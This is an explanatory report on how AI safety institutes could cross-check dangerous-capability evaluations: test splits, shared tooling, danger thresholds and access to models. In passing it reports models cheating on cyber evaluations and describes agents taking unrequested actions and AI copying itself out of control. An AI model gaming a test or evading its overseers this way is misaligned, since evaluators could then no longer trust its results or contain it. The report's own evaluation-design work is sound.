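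AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The July guidance cites it as an "initial public draft", and NIST's list of the American institute's announcements, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version. The list is weak evidence, because it also omits the January draft. Still, ten members seem to have built their first common guidance on a text that one of them can rewrite. They could limit the effect of a rewrite by citing a dated version and deciding for themselves whether to adopt later changes.

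The United States openly wants this kind of influence. NIST wrote in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. By October CAISI had a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". (The American government now calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Other members may reasonably dislike that aim and still use the American text, provided they can see how it works and depart from it.

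Formal standardization is slower. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years and keep most of them behind a paywall. The paper also separates measurement standards, which cover how to test something, from interface standards, which cover how systems connect. It recommends settling measurement standards among like-minded countries that can move quickly, and interface standards among as many countries as possible. By that reasoning, the Network should keep working on scoring rules itself but offer its log format to everyone. This seems right, because governments may argue for years about what counts as a dangerous answer, but few have a reason to care about the order of settings in a log file.

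### Same marking, different prompts

The guidance distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. The Network holds that marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria, graders and rubrics (written guides to what an answer must contain to earn each mark). Prompts and settings may differ, depending on what the evaluators want to learn.

Suppose an institute compares two models on the same hacking tasks. The first works best when told to write a plan, but that instruction makes the second ramble. If the institute gives both models the planning prompt, it will underestimate the second. To measure each model's capabilities, it should find the best prompt for each and score both the same way. To test whether the planning prompt itself helps, it would have to keep all other settings fixed.

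The same distinction applies when two institutes, A and B, test the same model. If B wants to check that A ran its test correctly, it should copy A's entire setup. If B wants to know whether A found the limit of the model's ability, it should write its own prompts but keep A's scorer. If B then gets a higher score, A's elicitation was probably too weak, since both institutes marked the answers the same way. The parsing error in the Network's pilot was a marking error, so no choice of prompts could have justified it.

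The prompt and the scoring method affect each other. A parser that looks for the word "Answer" works better when the prompt tells the model to write that word. An LLM judge may give higher scores to long, cautious answers, and changing the prompt can produce more of them. The Network therefore wants evaluators to check the judge's scores against human scores, and suggests using several judges or rubrics.

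### Keeping some questions back

Testers who can adjust prompts may be tempted to try many and report only the best score, which can be high by luck. Suppose a test has 40 items and a model has a 50% chance of solving each, whatever the prompt. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. If a tester tries 20 prompts, and luck affects each score separately, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The tester would then report about 65% instead of 50%.

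The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the test items into three groups with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which testers read closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at until the tuning is over and which alone supplies the reported score.

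In the 40-item example, the evaluation set would have 8 to 12 items. Luck in choosing the prompt would no longer inflate the score, but with 10 items the standard error would be about 16 points, twice as large as before. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. Agent tests are expensive to build and often have few tasks, so testers may have to accept either a small evaluation set or less tuning. Repeating each task reduces the error from the model's own randomness, but it doesn't make ten tasks more representative of hacking in general.

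When institute A shares a test with institute B, it also has to say which items it used to tune prompts and which it kept back for scoring. If A sends all 40 items unlabelled, B may tune its prompts on items that A kept back, and B's score would then be too high for a fair comparison. If B makes its own split, the two institutes will report results on different questions.

### What the guidance leaves out

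A's test is outside the scope of the guidance, because it is an agent evaluation. The Network notes that many of its practices apply to agents too, but refers readers elsewhere for advice on tools, sandboxes and reliability. It also excludes:

- safeguard testing
- human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with a model and what they achieve with, say, an internet search
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whatever it is capable of
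- assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field
- the interpretation of results.

In an emergency, institutes would probably need the guidance on testing agents most. The worst cyber findings come from agents, and agent tests have the most settings for two institutes to get wrong. One institute can't properly audit another's logs unless it knows what the other counted as help, a new attempt or a success. The two institutes could easily write down these definitions in advance, but would have trouble agreeing on them during an emergency, with ministers waiting.

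Safeguard testing comes next, because B could do it straight away on the customer version of the model. A shared protocol would let B's staff spend the first day trying known ways round the safeguards and send A results it could use. If they had to improvise the tests, a failure to break the safeguards would be hard to interpret.

Uplift studies are too slow to start in a crisis because testers have to recruit people, train them and watch them work. Their results matter most when the feared threat is a biological or chemical weapon, so institutes need to be able to read each other's finished studies. The American institute has begun to address this gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment as a draft on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Propensity tests would become a higher priority if the emergency were a model acting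 against its instructions rather than a customer misusing it.

Interpreting results is partly a statistical problem, and the institutes can build on existing work for that part. In AI 800-3, a companion to the benchmark draft, NIST used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that a statistical model of the scores can often measure their uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But B's ministers can't use a formula to work out what a 60% success rate in a simulated network means for a real hospital.

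The AI Security Institute reported after the Seoul meeting that the Network's next best practices would focus particularly on agents. It also published an engineering playbook. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, including how to build realistic environments and how to score an agent's steps as well as the outcome. The British and American institutes have written a joint paper on reading logs.

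These two institutes have also tested an agentic skill together. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (no relation to the Singaporean tool), came out on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model's free release, due by 27 July, as still to come, so the institutes seem to have finished a first joint assessment within eleven days. That is quick for two governments, but it is more than five times as long as B has, and few pairs of institutes have worked together as often as these two.

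Guidance for agents will also have to cover containment, because an agent can do damage during a test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, offers voluntary advice to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It deals with cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Two of its ten practices are to collect and keep evidence, and to verify containment before restarting an agent. If B reruns A's test in a hurry, on a sandbox it has never used, B takes on the risk of the agent doing damage. The log then also serves as evidence of what the agent did.

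### One toolkit, one bug

The main objection to a shared toolkit such as Inspect is that every institute using it also gets its faults. UK AISI's list of changes to the software includes a fix for long responses from Google's Gemini models, which had been stopping at an output limit. Two institutes running the faulty version could have cut off the same answers, arrived at the same low score and taken their agreement as evidence that the score was correct.

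As an invented example, suppose institutes A and B each write their own software, and each program has a 10% chance of a serious undetected fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both programs have one is 1%. Now suppose a shared toolkit has more users looking for faults, which lowers the chance of one to 3%. Each institute is less likely to be wrong, but the chance that both are wrong together rises from 1% to 3%. The shared toolkit is therefore better if B relies on A's result, but worse if B reruns the test as a check.

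Institutes can avoid much of this dilemma because they can share a format without sharing code. Transluce, an AI research organisation, provides tools that convert Inspect's logs for use in Docent, its own software for studying what agents did. B could likewise read A's logs with a program that UK AISI had no part in writing. Repackaging existing code under a new name isn't enough, however, because the copy can inherit bugs. *Package system files*, the technical notes to an add-on for the programming language R, describes a bundled copy of Inspect's log viewer that came with a bug in how it handled requests for two logs at once. The add-on's developers had to patch it themselves.

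Separate code for reading logs can't recover text that the software cut off before saving a model's answer. To catch that kind of fault, B has to send at least a few items to the model through different software and compare the raw answers. It could do this well within 48 hours, using harmless items on the customer version of the model.

Exchanging logs also creates a security problem. Until UK AISI changed it, Inspect's rescoring command could import a file listed in a log as its scorer, so rescoring someone else's results might run their code. An institute that receives an urgent log from abroad should therefore confirm who sent it, open it on an isolated machine, and score the answers with its own copy of the scorer.

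## Common threat categories and danger thresholds

Two institutes, A and B, could run the same test with the same settings, both see six successful break-ins in ten attempts, and still give their governments different advice. A's rules might call for a public warning about any model that can break into a defended network without help. B might have no rule about networks, or one that applies only if the model can also hide from defenders. Common protocols make scores comparable, but each institute still has to decide what a score is evidence of and what score is too high.

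Four terms are easy to confuse here:

- A threat category is a heading under which people file dangers, such as "cyberattack" or "biological weapons".
- A threat model is the path from a capability to harm: who would use the AI, what they lack without it, what they would attack, and what would follow.
- A threshold, as before, is the level at which a company or government has said it will act.
- A severity rating grades how bad an event is, or how bad a software flaw would be if someone used it.

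A's finding belongs in the cyberattack category. The threat model might be that a criminal gang bypasses the safeguards and locks a hospital's records. The threshold might be "breaks into a defended network without human help". A severity rating would grade the damage to the hospital, but no damage has occurred yet.

Capability thresholds and software severity ratings are easily confused because both can use the word "critical". OpenAI uses it for its highest capability threshold. A hospital's security staff use it for the most severe software flaws, which usually require a fix at once. If an institute forwards only the word "critical" to a hospital, the staff may start looking for a fix that doesn't exist.

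### How four frameworks divide the danger

OpenAI set its thresholds in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting that document by August 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July. This section uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

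| | Cyber | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: attacks hardened targets in new ways, from a general goal and without human help | High: helps someone with basic training make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert develop a dangerous new one | No threshold under this name; the nearest is AI self-improvement |
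| Anthropic | No threshold | Helps people with, say, a science degree make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A separate threshold covers new weapons | An AI has enough access, autonomy and stealth that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Understands its situation and hides well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control |
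| EU Code | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks; the developer sets the level | Enables attacks or accidents; the developer sets the level | People can't reliably direct, change or shut down the model; the developer sets the level |

The empty cyber cell is surprising because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks. Anthropic reserves this policy for risks it considers catastrophic and addresses other dangers elsewhere. For example, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's safeguards to stop customers from finding new ways to break widely used encryption. A foreign institute that looked only at the thresholds would miss these safeguards.

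The biological thresholds are less alike than they look. Suppose an uplift study finds that 5 in 100 students complete a laboratory task with an internet search, and 15 in 100 with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, or raised it by ten percentage points. OpenAI's High level is about making a weapon, so the result is fairly direct evidence for it. Anthropic's threshold also includes using the weapon, which the students didn't attempt. None of the four frameworks sets a number for how much extra help would meet its threshold.

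The baselines differ too. OpenAI defines its High level relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's example baseline for its new weapons threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. If an institute gives its comparison group a current chatbot, it will find less uplift than it would against either company's baseline.

Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on how people use an AI as well as on what it can do. It applies only to an AI that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be over the threshold inside Anthropic and under it at a small firm, and an institute could not determine which applies by testing the model alone.

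AI that speeds up AI research is even harder to categorize. The European code lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control, while OpenAI and Anthropic each give automated research its own threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which the company had to clarify. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is 9×. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, which is 9² or 81×, rather than the 18× a reader might expect. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is progress five times as fast as in 2024. On the same baseline, a full year at that pace would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000×.

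A company can also give two answers about the same threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on the progress it expected. A document dated one day earlier says that its newest released model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing is about the company's direction and the earlier document is about one model. An institute that relays "Anthropic has crossed its threshold" should therefore specify whether it means the company's direction or a particular model.

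### Catalogues with other purposes

The public taxonomies that institutes might adopt as a neutral vocabulary were built for other purposes. MITRE ATLAS, from the American nonprofit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as tampering with training data, to help security teams defend their own AI. In A's test, the AI attacks an ordinary network, so MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, is more useful. A and B could both use its terms to name the steps in a log.

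The MIT AI Risk Repository is a much broader collection. Its first edition, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, contained more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. It sorts them by cause (a person or an AI, on purpose or by accident, before or after release) and into seven domains. Researchers can use it to check whether they have overlooked a kind of risk. It has no thresholds for when an institute should act.

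### One finding under each framework

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published a result close to A's invented one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy's builders had not planted a way in, and its security controls were stronger than those of the small, weakly defended network that Mythos Preview beat in April.

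GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The test conditions matter as much as this result. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models a head start.

If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate under these conditions is above 79%. Institutes could accept this statistical estimate and still disagree about what to call the finding.

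According to UK AISI, the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in either of two ways. The first is to develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero Energy is weak evidence of this because it is a single simulated network. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy fits this much better, though the head start weakens the match.

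A lot then depends on what "hardened" means. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular and UK AISI don't necessarily contradict each other, since a network can have strong controls without being fully hardened. But B's minister could receive "Critical" from one tester and "not against fully hardened targets" from the other about the same model, and she couldn't tell from either phrase how the local hospital's security compares.

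OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post that gave Astra the rating, describes the level more loosely. It says the model can attack many "well-protected systems" when it has "the right tools and access", but omits the words "real-world critical". An institute that worked from the post would probably apply the label sooner than one that worked from the full definition.

The table below shows what would follow if each company had built the model itself and received UK AISI's finding.

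| Framework | What it would call the finding | What the finding would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | Stronger safeguards, during development as well as at release |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold; possibly evidence about sabotage | Nothing automatic. The company could tighten its usage rules or discuss the finding in its next risk report |
| Google DeepMind | Evidence towards its cyber threshold | A closer assessment. If the model is over the threshold, a safety case before general release |
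| EU Code | A cyber offence risk, at a level the developer has defined | A new decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and an updated report to the AI Office if the finding undermines the old one |
| MITRE ATLAS | Mostly outside its scope | Nothing |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A cyberattack by a malicious user, or a dangerous capability of the AI | Nothing |

The finding changed little at OpenAI, which had given Astra its rating three months earlier. The company had already responded with measures such as monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and requiring it to pass an alignment check before staff could use it. A "Critical" rating did not mean that OpenAI would keep the model off the market.

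*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on UK AISI's new ranges, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This public response didn't depend on any company's threshold. B's government could give the same advice without first settling what "Critical" means.

### Whether evaluations need a risk model

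The Network has not agreed on whether an evaluation should start from an explicit "risk model", the AI Security Institute's term for a theory of how the measured characteristic could lead to real-world harm. The Institute lists this among the questions left open after the San Diego meeting. A risk model ties a test to concrete scenarios, but people at the meeting pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. The Network's July 2026 guidance didn't settle the question because it left out the interpretation of results.

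The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a "threat-modelled" network, a term that can mislead. Security engineers normally use it when a network's designers have worked out how an attacker might get in. It doesn't mean that anyone has traced the path from the test result to a harm such as a hospital being unable to treat its patients.

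B's staff could sketch that path in four steps and put the available evidence beside each:

1. A customer gets round the safeguards. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
2. The model breaks into a well-protected network. UK AISI's 12 successes belong here.
3. The defenders fail to stop it. UK AISI had no defenders in its test. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra tasks in evading detection, and it succeeded at 52% of them, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.
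4. The break-in harms patients. No model test can measure this, because it depends on the hospital's backups and staff.

Multiplying the percentages would give a figure that means very little. The 91.5% is an average over a set of requests. If the other 8.5% reliably work, an attacker who learns one of them has a success rate close to 100%. The evasion tasks were also run separately from Zero Energy.

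Even without a total, B can use the four steps to decide where to spend its two days. Step 2 is well supported, so B can test step 1 on the customer version and ask its own hospitals about steps 3 and 4.

The case against requiring a risk model is that people can argue about one indefinitely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much work one can involve. Its section on misaligned AI rests on eight main claims, including that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. An institute that had to finish something similar before reporting an alarming score would report too late. A risk model may also leave out the way the harm actually happens, and a test of general ability could detect a danger that nobody had thought of.

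A sensible compromise is for testers to add a paragraph describing the path they have in mind and marking which steps they tested. They don't need to estimate probabilities, and they can skip the paragraph for routine benchmark runs.

### One common scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from 2026, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. US agencies would set the levels and specify the safeguards for each. The scale is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and the agencies would have six months to publish it.

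There is a good argument for such a scale in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard terms for nuclear incidents, which let different bodies interpret an event quickly without having to agree on definitions during the crisis. The paper also cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

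However, Mengesha doubts that AI incidents can be sorted as neatly as nuclear ones. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory, and an AI might copy itself out of a company's control without being able to do much afterwards. A single scale would force such cases into one level, or leave officials arguing over the level when they should be discussing the incident.

Zero Energy shows another drawback of common danger levels. Suppose level 4 meant "breaks into a hardened network without human help". UK AISI might assign GPT-6.2 Astra level 4, while another institute might choose level 3 because nobody was defending the network. They could prevent this disagreement by tying the level to one reference test with fixed conditions. But the model succeeded every time on UK AISI's hardest range, so that range cannot distinguish it from a stronger model. The testers would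 have to keep replacing the test that defines the scale.

A scale that prescribes safeguards would also partly decide for each country how much risk to accept. A government with poorly protected hospitals has reason to act at a lower capability level than one with well-protected hospitals. Countries would find it even harder to accept a scale that another country wrote alone. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common international measurements but also argues that the United States should lead. A scale that measures only capability and leaves each government free to choose its response would have a better chance of adoption.

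### A translation table

The alternative is to leave the frameworks unchanged and publish a table of equivalents. Institutes could do this quickly because no company or government would have to change its rules. The table of labels for Zero Energy is a rough version of this and already has the main defects.

Some terms have no equivalent, and people making a translation table would be tempted to invent one. Other terms lose information when translated. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical, but both would come under "cyber offence" in the European code. If one institute translated "Critical" into the European term and another translated it back, the second couldn't tell whether the first had tested the model that always broke in or the one that never did.

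A table would also go out of date. Anthropic (2026) reports that it rewrote its policy on 24 February and revised it on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July (version 3.4). That is a new version about every five weeks, and at least two of them changed the wording of a threshold. The February rewrite also changed what a threshold triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone, so if B relied on a table from January, it would expect a pause that Anthropic no longer promises.

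Translating each of n frameworks directly into every other takes n(n − 1) translations, which is 12 for four frameworks and 380 for twenty. If testers instead describe their findings in plain facts, each framework needs only one set of rules for interpreting them, so twenty frameworks need 20 sets.

In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and no human help, succeeded in all 12 runs against a simulated company network. The network had strong controls and no planted way in, but it had no active defenders, and the model was given extra starting access by mistake. Any institute could apply its own threshold to this short description. The drawback is that B needs someone able to do so, and its ministers don't get a one-word answer from abroad.

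A dated table would still help B predict what others will do. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file "if-then" plans in advance. Each plan would list the thresholds that would make the filer act, the action it would take and the resources it had set aside. If the developer in A's case had filed one, B could check on the first morning whether the company planned to restrict the model.

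## Access to models and to hazardous test material

A filed plan would tell Institute B what the developer intends to do, but it wouldn't help B decide whether Institute A's finding is right. To check the finding, B needs access to at least one of these:

- The model. Customers reach it through an app or a paid connection, with the safeguards on. Some testers get a version with the safeguards removed, or an internal version that the developer hasn't released.
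- The test items, meaning the tasks, the simulated network and the scoring rules.
- The evaluation logs, which show what the model did.

The developer decides who may use the model without safeguards, and institute A decides who may receive its test. The logs can contain confidential information from both parties, so A may need the developer's consent before sending them.

### How much of a model a tester sees

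*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

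A developer can remove the safeguards without granting deeper access, by giving a black-box tester a version that never refuses. That was all A needed for its break-in test. B also has black-box access, but only to the customer version, and usage limits may prevent it from making enough runs. Seeing the model's reasoning would help B tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

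Access also includes time with the model and information about it. Some outside evaluators get more than 20 working days with a model, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An institute could use these levels as shorthand in a report, but they don't fit every case. For example, anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading the parameters its developer has published, but may know almost nothing about its training.

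### Agreements, powers and goodwill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. The Washington think tank CEPA lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI says the government's broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere also include commitments to work with it. In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

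None of this gives the institute a right of access to the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that, and the institute isn't asking for such powers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's role as contributing expertise, not imposing requirements.

CAISI also relies on agreements. In August 2024 it signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. In April 2024, the British and American institutes had agreed to share access to models. According to UK AISI, they then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those tests are a good precedent for B, although the institutes had arranged them in advance and had the developers' cooperation.

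The US government has since added a voluntary framework for testing whether new American models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that an executive order of 2 June called for the framework and that the White House finished it by the August deadline. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and foreign institutes that haven't seen it can hardly make their own tests compatible with it. CEPA reports that the United States has also run a classified benchmarking process since June, so some American results may be closed even to friendly institutes.

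The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three backed by legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, of which the office is part, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They suit an investigation better than a 48-hour deadline, because a formal request gives the company time to answer and a chance to dispute it. They also apply only to models on the European market.

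The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code says may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to those phrases, but this is their own reading. A company could reasonably claim that a week of black-box access is already best practice.

The other institutes in the Network have less to bargain with. In their joint tests, they mostly used models that anyone could download, so they didn't need the developers' permission.

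### Who could test Mythos Preview

The difference between legal power and actual access was plain in April 2026, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, UK AISI was the only non-American body given access to evaluate the model's safety, and it published its evaluation within a week. So probably at most two governments, the American and the British, could test the model. The Network's eight other members, including the EU and Japan, had to rely on others' reports.

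The EU's enforcement powers would not take effect for another four months. Even with them, the AI Office might have struggled to demand access to a model that Anthropic had not put on general sale in Europe. Britain, relying on goodwill, got more access in this case than the EU would have got by statute.

Britain's access to new models turned out to be fragile. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the White House asked both developers not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.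 It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

An American official said partners had to wait for the models because the government wanted to secure US systems first. This is partly reasonable, since a model that finds new software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so delaying UK AISI's access also delays the people who protect those hospitals.

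The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the US government dropped the request on about 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, more than eight times as long as B has. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust". That partnership did not prevent the gap in access, so B shouldn't plan on getting an American model during a crisis.

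### Four ways to check A's finding

B could ask for the model, send A a test of its own, read A's logs, or have its staff watch while A runs the test again.

| Method | Likely speed | What B has to trust | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the model without safeguards | Hours to connect once the developer agrees; weeks to build a comparable test | That the developer has supplied the same version A tested | A model that will help with attacks, if B's security is poor |
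| B sends its test to A | A day or two, if both use the same software | That A runs the test as B wrote it and returns every result | B's test items, to A and possibly to the developer |
| B reads A's logs | Hours | That the logs are complete and nobody has edited them | Attack methods, A's test items and the developer's secrets |
| B's staff watch a rerun | One to two days, including travel | That A's network and model are what A says they are | Whatever the visitors see, though they need not take copies |

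Getting the model is the worst choice in this case, although it would give B the most independence. B would need the developer's consent, and perhaps that of the developer's government, and would still have no network to test on. An open-weight model is the exception, because B could download it that afternoon and would need only the test.

Sending a test to A works better if B prepared it earlier. B has nothing as hard as A's simulated network, but it might have twenty unpublished hacking puzzles that no developer has seen. A could run them overnight on the version of the model without safeguards. A high score would show that the model's skill isn't limited to A's own network. B may not be able to use the puzzles again, though, because A usually reaches the model through the developer's servers, which receive the questions. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may have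 memorized the answers.

Logs are by far the quickest option. B's specialists should pick the runs to read at random instead of accepting A's selection. They should also check whether the model took shortcuts. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the model reached the target file because A had left a password in the wrong folder, the six successes would be much weaker evidence of its capability.

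A rerun protects B against a misleading log. In UK AISI's Zero Energy test, the fastest run took over five hours, so ten runs of that length, one after another, would take about 53 hours. B would have to watch several at once or do fewer. Three would be enough to show B's staff that the model can break in, because that takes only one success. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent runs is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Three runs would be too few, though, to tell reliably whether the true rate is 60% or 40%.

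The visitors could make the demonstration more convincing by giving A, just before the start, a random phrase to put in the target file. If the model reports the phrase, they know they aren't watching a recording. They would also need to read the instructions to make sure nobody had given the model the phrase.

According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources choose between methods by first settling which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests. A precautionary warning to hospitals would do little harm if A is wrong, so a few hours with the logs should be enough for B to justify it. Asking the developer to withdraw a product on sale in several countries would do far more, so B should want a rerun first. B could read the logs on the first day while A prepares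 the rerun for the second.

### Testing without seeing

A technical way round some of these leaks is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. Suppose a developer won't release its model and an institute won't release its biology questions. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score the answers.
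2. The chip loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, so that both sides can confirm that nobody has altered the code.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the institute sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the enclave can unlock them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed result, such as a total score.

The developer never sees the questions, and the institute never holds the model. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. If the program reports a score for every question, the scores also reveal which topics the institute tested.

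The nonprofit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, using a small public model and public questions as stand-ins. The test worked and showed that the steps fit together, but it provided little evidence of what would happen with a model thousands of times larger. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale. The same goes for zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data.

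An enclave would be of limited use to B even if it were ready. A's test needs a whole simulated network, and B's specialists want to read the transcripts, which a total score would hide. Enclaves suit written questions about weapons much better, because the questions and answers may both be hazardous and the other side often needs only a score.

Remote access through a restricted connection is less ambitious and already practical. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers use selected tools on it. It can issue temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what their work requires, and record every action. Information can still leak. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that testers who receive token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design.

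### Open methods, closed datasets

Canada's institute has argued within the Network that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. They should publish each test's purpose and method, since other people can't otherwise trust or compare the results. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the exceptions include datasets about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and what testers have learned about getting round safeguards.

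There are two reasons to withhold test material. Some of it could help an attacker, and remains dangerous for as long as the weakness it reveals exists. Other material is harmless but spoils the test if a model sees it in training, so an institute can safely publish it once it has retired the test.

A could apply the Canadian rule by publishing the number of tasks, the skills they cover, the settings, the scoring rule and one harmless example. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of all the files. The fingerprint doesn't reveal anything about the contents, but if A later shows the files to B, B can confirm that A hasn't changed them.

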